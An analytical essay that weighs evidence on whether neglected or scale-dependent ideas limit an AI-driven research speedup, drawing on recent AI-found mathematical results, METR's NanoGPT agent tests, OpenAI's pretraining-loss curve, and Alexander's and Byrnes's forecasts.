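Ideas that help more at large scale are easy to miss in small tests. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example in which a design called mixture of experts makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 FLOP and four times as efficient at 10^25. Davidson thinks such ideas would slow automated research only a little, because companies probably measure their progress every few months, and their training runs don't grow much in that time. But someone testing an old idea like this at 10^20 FLOP would see a gain of only 10% and might well drop it.

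Besides computing power for experiments, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers possible shortages of compute to run the AI researchers, compute to train new models, data, and human labour for whatever the AI systems can't do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves out shortages of compute for training and experiments, but accounts for parallel researchers duplicating each other's work.

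### Three results in mathematics

Mathematics needs almost no data or equipment, so missing inputs explain less there than they do in machine learning.

In 1939, Ott-Heinrich Keller posed the Jacobian conjecture, which was that a map made of polynomials always has a polynomial inverse if its Jacobian determinant is a constant other than zero. This determinant measures how much the map stretches areas near each point. For example, the map that sends (x, y) to (x + y², y) has a determinant of 1 everywhere, and the polynomial map that sends (x, y) to (x − y², y) undoes it.

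In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three variables. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) report in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* that the announcement credits Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and the AI model Claude Fable with work that led to the counterexample. Any counterexample must send two different points to the same place, so checking one takes little more than multiplying out the determinant and substituting the points. Ramos and others checked this one with proof software on the day of the announcement. The mathematician Terence Tao called it extremely quick to verify but very unlikely to turn up in a brute-force search (*A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, What's new, 2026).

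The inputs had therefore existed for decades, and others believed the result at once. But many people had worked on this notorious problem, so the premise that few people were looking is false here. In the waiting-time model, the number of people working on it, n, was large and each person's chance of success was tiny.

The neglect explanation could still be right if almost everyone was trying to prove the conjecture. The search for a counterexample could then have been neglected even though the problem was famous. In *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, Cook (2026) wondered which answer most mathematicians had expected and asked Claude, which replied that nobody had found a counterexample.

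The unit distance problem, which Paul Erdős posed in 1946, is to find how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős conjectured that the number grows hardly faster than n. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved this with an arrangement that has about n^(1+ε) such pairs. *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that ε was only about 10^−38, but that the mathematician Will Sawin soon raised the exponent to about 1.014. Sawin's quick success suggests that people could make progress once they knew that the conjecture was false and had seen a method. But the method relied on advanced results from algebraic number theory, so it was not available for all of the eighty years since Erdős posed the problem.

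The third result concerns the Fourier transform, which S4 uses to compute its convolutions. Since 1965, programmers have computed the transform of n numbers in roughly n log n steps. In October 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated algorithm that needs very slightly fewer steps, as Aaronson describes in *The Mathocalypse*, and in November it published a better one. Although the subject is famous, few people may have been looking for a faster method, because those who believed n log n was the limit had little reason to look.

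| Result | Were the inputs available much earlier? | Were few people looking? |
|---|---|---|
| Jacobian counterexample | Yes | No, though perhaps few sought a counterexample |
| Unit distance disproof | Partly; it uses advanced number theory | No |
| Faster Fourier transform | No equipment or data needed | Perhaps, if most thought it impossible |

All three support the premise that findable results can go unfound for a long time, but they are weak evidence that ordinary newcomers would have found those results. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in the post *Perplexity and Intelligence* that OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year. The groundbreaking results began when it switched to a better model. Weaker models could have made any number of attempts in that year, so the chance of success per attempt seems to have mattered more than the number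 of attempts. Mathematicians in 2015 also had no such model, and making one took enormous amounts of compute and text.

The three solved problems don't show how many other famous problems the same models tried and failed to solve. That number would be better evidence of how many findable results remain.

### AI agents on a small training problem

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of performance as fast as possible. Volunteers cut the time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes through 82 successive improvements. The contest also produced Muon, a training algorithm that researchers have since adopted widely, so small experiments can produce techniques that are useful elsewhere.

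METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, used the contest to compare AI agents with people. It interviewed two prolific contributors and estimated that each 1% gain in speed costs about $2,500 of human labour. It then had six AI models try to improve the record of March 2026, with a budget of about $10,000 each. At the human rate, that would buy a gain of about 4%. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR repeated the measurements.

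An agent that beats a person on a budget of $1,000 doesn't produce ten times the gain when it is run ten times. METR explains this by comparing research to picking apples. An agent can reach only certain kinds of improvement, and once it has made those, a second copy has none left to make. A thousand copies of one model may therefore add much less than a thousand people with different training, and that kind of difference would have helped with backpropagation in the 1960s.

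Experiments made up 70 to 90% of the cost of most runs, although METR thinks its agents ran more of them than necessary. The human side of the comparison is also uncertain, because it rests on two interviews and an AI model's guesses about the effort behind each record. Stronger models have appeared since July, so the test is already dated. METR also did not test people and agents working together.

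NanoGPT is a version of the Transformer that people had already improved dozens of times, so the test reveals little about neglected designs. A closer test is ASI-Arch, an AI system that searched for new forms of linear attention. It started from DeltaNet, the recurrent design that had gone three years without a fast algorithm. *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery* (2025) reports that ASI-Arch ran 1,773 experiments in 20,000 GPU-hours, about 11 hours each, and found 106 designs that outperformed earlier linear-attention designs. The models were small, and the best designs mostly recombined familiar parts such as gates and convolutions. Linear attention was also no longer neglected by 2025. The search shows that AI systems can refine an unpopular family with modest compute once somebody has chosen it, but people still have to make that choice, which is the harder step.

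### The fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss

In pretraining, the first and usually the longest stage of making a language model, the model learns to predict text. Progress in pretraining was already fast. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given performance every six to eight months.

In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of its models since GPT-3.5, measured on code from its own products and tools that the models had not seen in training. The loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity, was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began to solve famous mathematical problems. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 had a perplexity of 2.7 and the last of these models 2.1.

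*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR by Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), fits two straight lines to these losses, leaving out OpenAI's internal model. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Getting from 0.91 to 0.76 would take almost seven years at the earlier rate and just under a year at the later one.

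The factor of seven exaggerates the change in research productivity, because the earlier period includes a long standstill. The commentator Zvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, which was released almost three years earlier. A change in how OpenAI split text into tokens may also have distorted the curve, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects its shape is an artefact of the measurement.

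OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and "in a smaller part to automation". It also says that AI systems have contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models. In this account, OpenAI does not credit the revival of a neglected idea.

gw (2026), a LessWrong contributor, argues in *gw's Shortform* that the drop in loss can be explained without any research by AI systems. OpenAI had failed to enlarge its pretraining runs for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described the model of about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition together. On gw's account, human discoveries accumulated while a technical problem kept OpenAI from using them, and the loss fell quickly once OpenAI solved the problem and used the compute it had been buying. gw does not claim to know this, but the timing fits. If gw is right,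 the technical problem delayed ideas that many people were already working on.

AI systems seem to account for more of the progress at Anthropic. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* summarises a METR investigation which found that the company's models were improving about twice as fast (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thinks that AI research by AI systems probably caused most of the increase. It saw no bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further, but Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the public version, so outsiders can't check the part most relevant to this question.

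The two findings are compatible because OpenAI's curve covers only pretraining, while METR's estimate for Anthropic is based on an index of finished models' abilities. Much of the recent improvement came from reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards a model for good answers. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) makes the general point that pretraining loss misses gains from later training. According to Kaplan's figures, reported in ITHome's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both had a loss of about 0.904 but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's version of the index. AI systems could therefore speed up a company's progress a great deal without the loss curve showing it.

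Pachocki expects this to change. He writes that machine learning has "a long history of simple insights being missed for years", and that an avalanche of advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027. The rule for setting initial weights, which came late, and the simplified diffusion loss are good examples of such insights. Pachocki also concedes that machine learning relies on experiments more than mathematics does. A model can find a counterexample by reasoning and have it checked within the hour, but a better training method has to be tested in training runs, which take compute the company could use for something else.

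### Alexander's waiting times

In May 2026, the essayist Scott Alexander argued in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, on Astral Codex Ten, that a new approach to AI might arrive soon. He was replying to some people who expect large language models to stall before AI matches human abilities, and who conclude that human-level AI is far off because it would need a new approach.

His estimate uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb by which something that has lasted T years will probably last about T more. In its usual form, the chance that the wait goes on for at least another t years is

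T / (T + t).

The Transformer appeared nine years before Alexander wrote, so the median wait for an equally important invention is another nine years. There is a 25% chance that it comes within a third of that time, or three years. Alexander dates deep learning to 2010, so the median wait for an advance that large is 16 years, with a 25% chance that it comes within a little over five.

An estimate from a single gap has a very wide range. By the same formula, after nine years, the middle 95% of possible further waits runs from about 12 weeks to 351 years. The estimate also depends heavily on which advances are on the list. Alexander's list has a 43-year gap between the multi-layer perceptron of 1967 and modern deep learning. Someone who used the rule in 1976 would have expected to wait nine more years, with a 21% chance of waiting at least 34. The wait was 34 years.

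Alexander regards Lindy's law as giving an upper bound on the wait for the next idea, because the number of AI researchers is growing quickly and AI systems will add to it. This growth would shorten the wait only if enough of the newcomers worked on new approaches, and growing fields tend to concentrate on popular ones. He expects the leading companies to avoid the risk of new approaches for as long as larger language models keep improving. If so, the next idea could be neglected now because the rival method still works, which is also why neural networks were neglected in 2000.

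He thinks such neglect would end quickly. If progress stalled, the laboratories would spend a few confused months trying the proposals they "already have lying around", then scale up whichever worked. Diffusion models are the best precedent, since only eleven months passed between Song and Ermon's paper and the model that led the field to adopt the approach. A company would also have the money and computers that Werbos and LeCun lacked.

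MiniMax's experience suggests that a few months is optimistic. The company spent about a year getting linear attention, already an unusually well-understood alternative, into a large model, then dropped it from the next one. An untried proposal may lack a fast GPU program, suitable data or one further trick, so a company that tests it for a month could reject it for reasons unrelated to its eventual value.

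### Byrnes's cheap alternative

Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies how AI might learn as the brain does, also expects AI that surpasses human abilities to come from an approach other than language models. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that this approach could come from a small group and need remarkably little compute. He guesses that once it does anything impressive, it might take zero to thirty person-years of further work to surpass human abilities.

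The brain learns from far less text than a language model and runs on about 20 watts. Byrnes has estimated that 10^14 operations a second would probably be enough to match it, which is close to the top speed of a single V100 GPU. Thirty years of learning at that rate would take about 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the 10^26 that Epoch AI assumed in its simulation of GPT-4-scale training.

If Byrnes is right, neglect is delaying this approach now. As with diffusion models in 2015, the necessary computers exist, but an idea is missing and few people study the approach.

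One objection is that the brain's efficiency shows only that some efficient method exists. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce it, and neuroscientists can't yet describe it well enough to write it as a program. The estimate of 10^14 is also uncertain by several powers of ten, because nobody knows how much of what a neuron does matters for thinking.

The first working version of an idea also tends to need far more compute than later versions, as AlexNet did. Researchers usually learn how to use less compute by experimenting on large machines first.

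Searching for an idea takes a lot of computation, even if a single run takes little. Eight modern data-centre cards, each running at a third of its top speed of 10^15 operations a second, would take about 14 months to perform 10^23 operations. Twenty attempts would take more than 20 years. A company with 10,000 such cards could make an attempt every eight or nine hours. Smaller experiments might guide the search, as they could have done for Mamba, but if the idea's benefits appear only in full-length runs, the companies that now neglect it are the most likely to find it.
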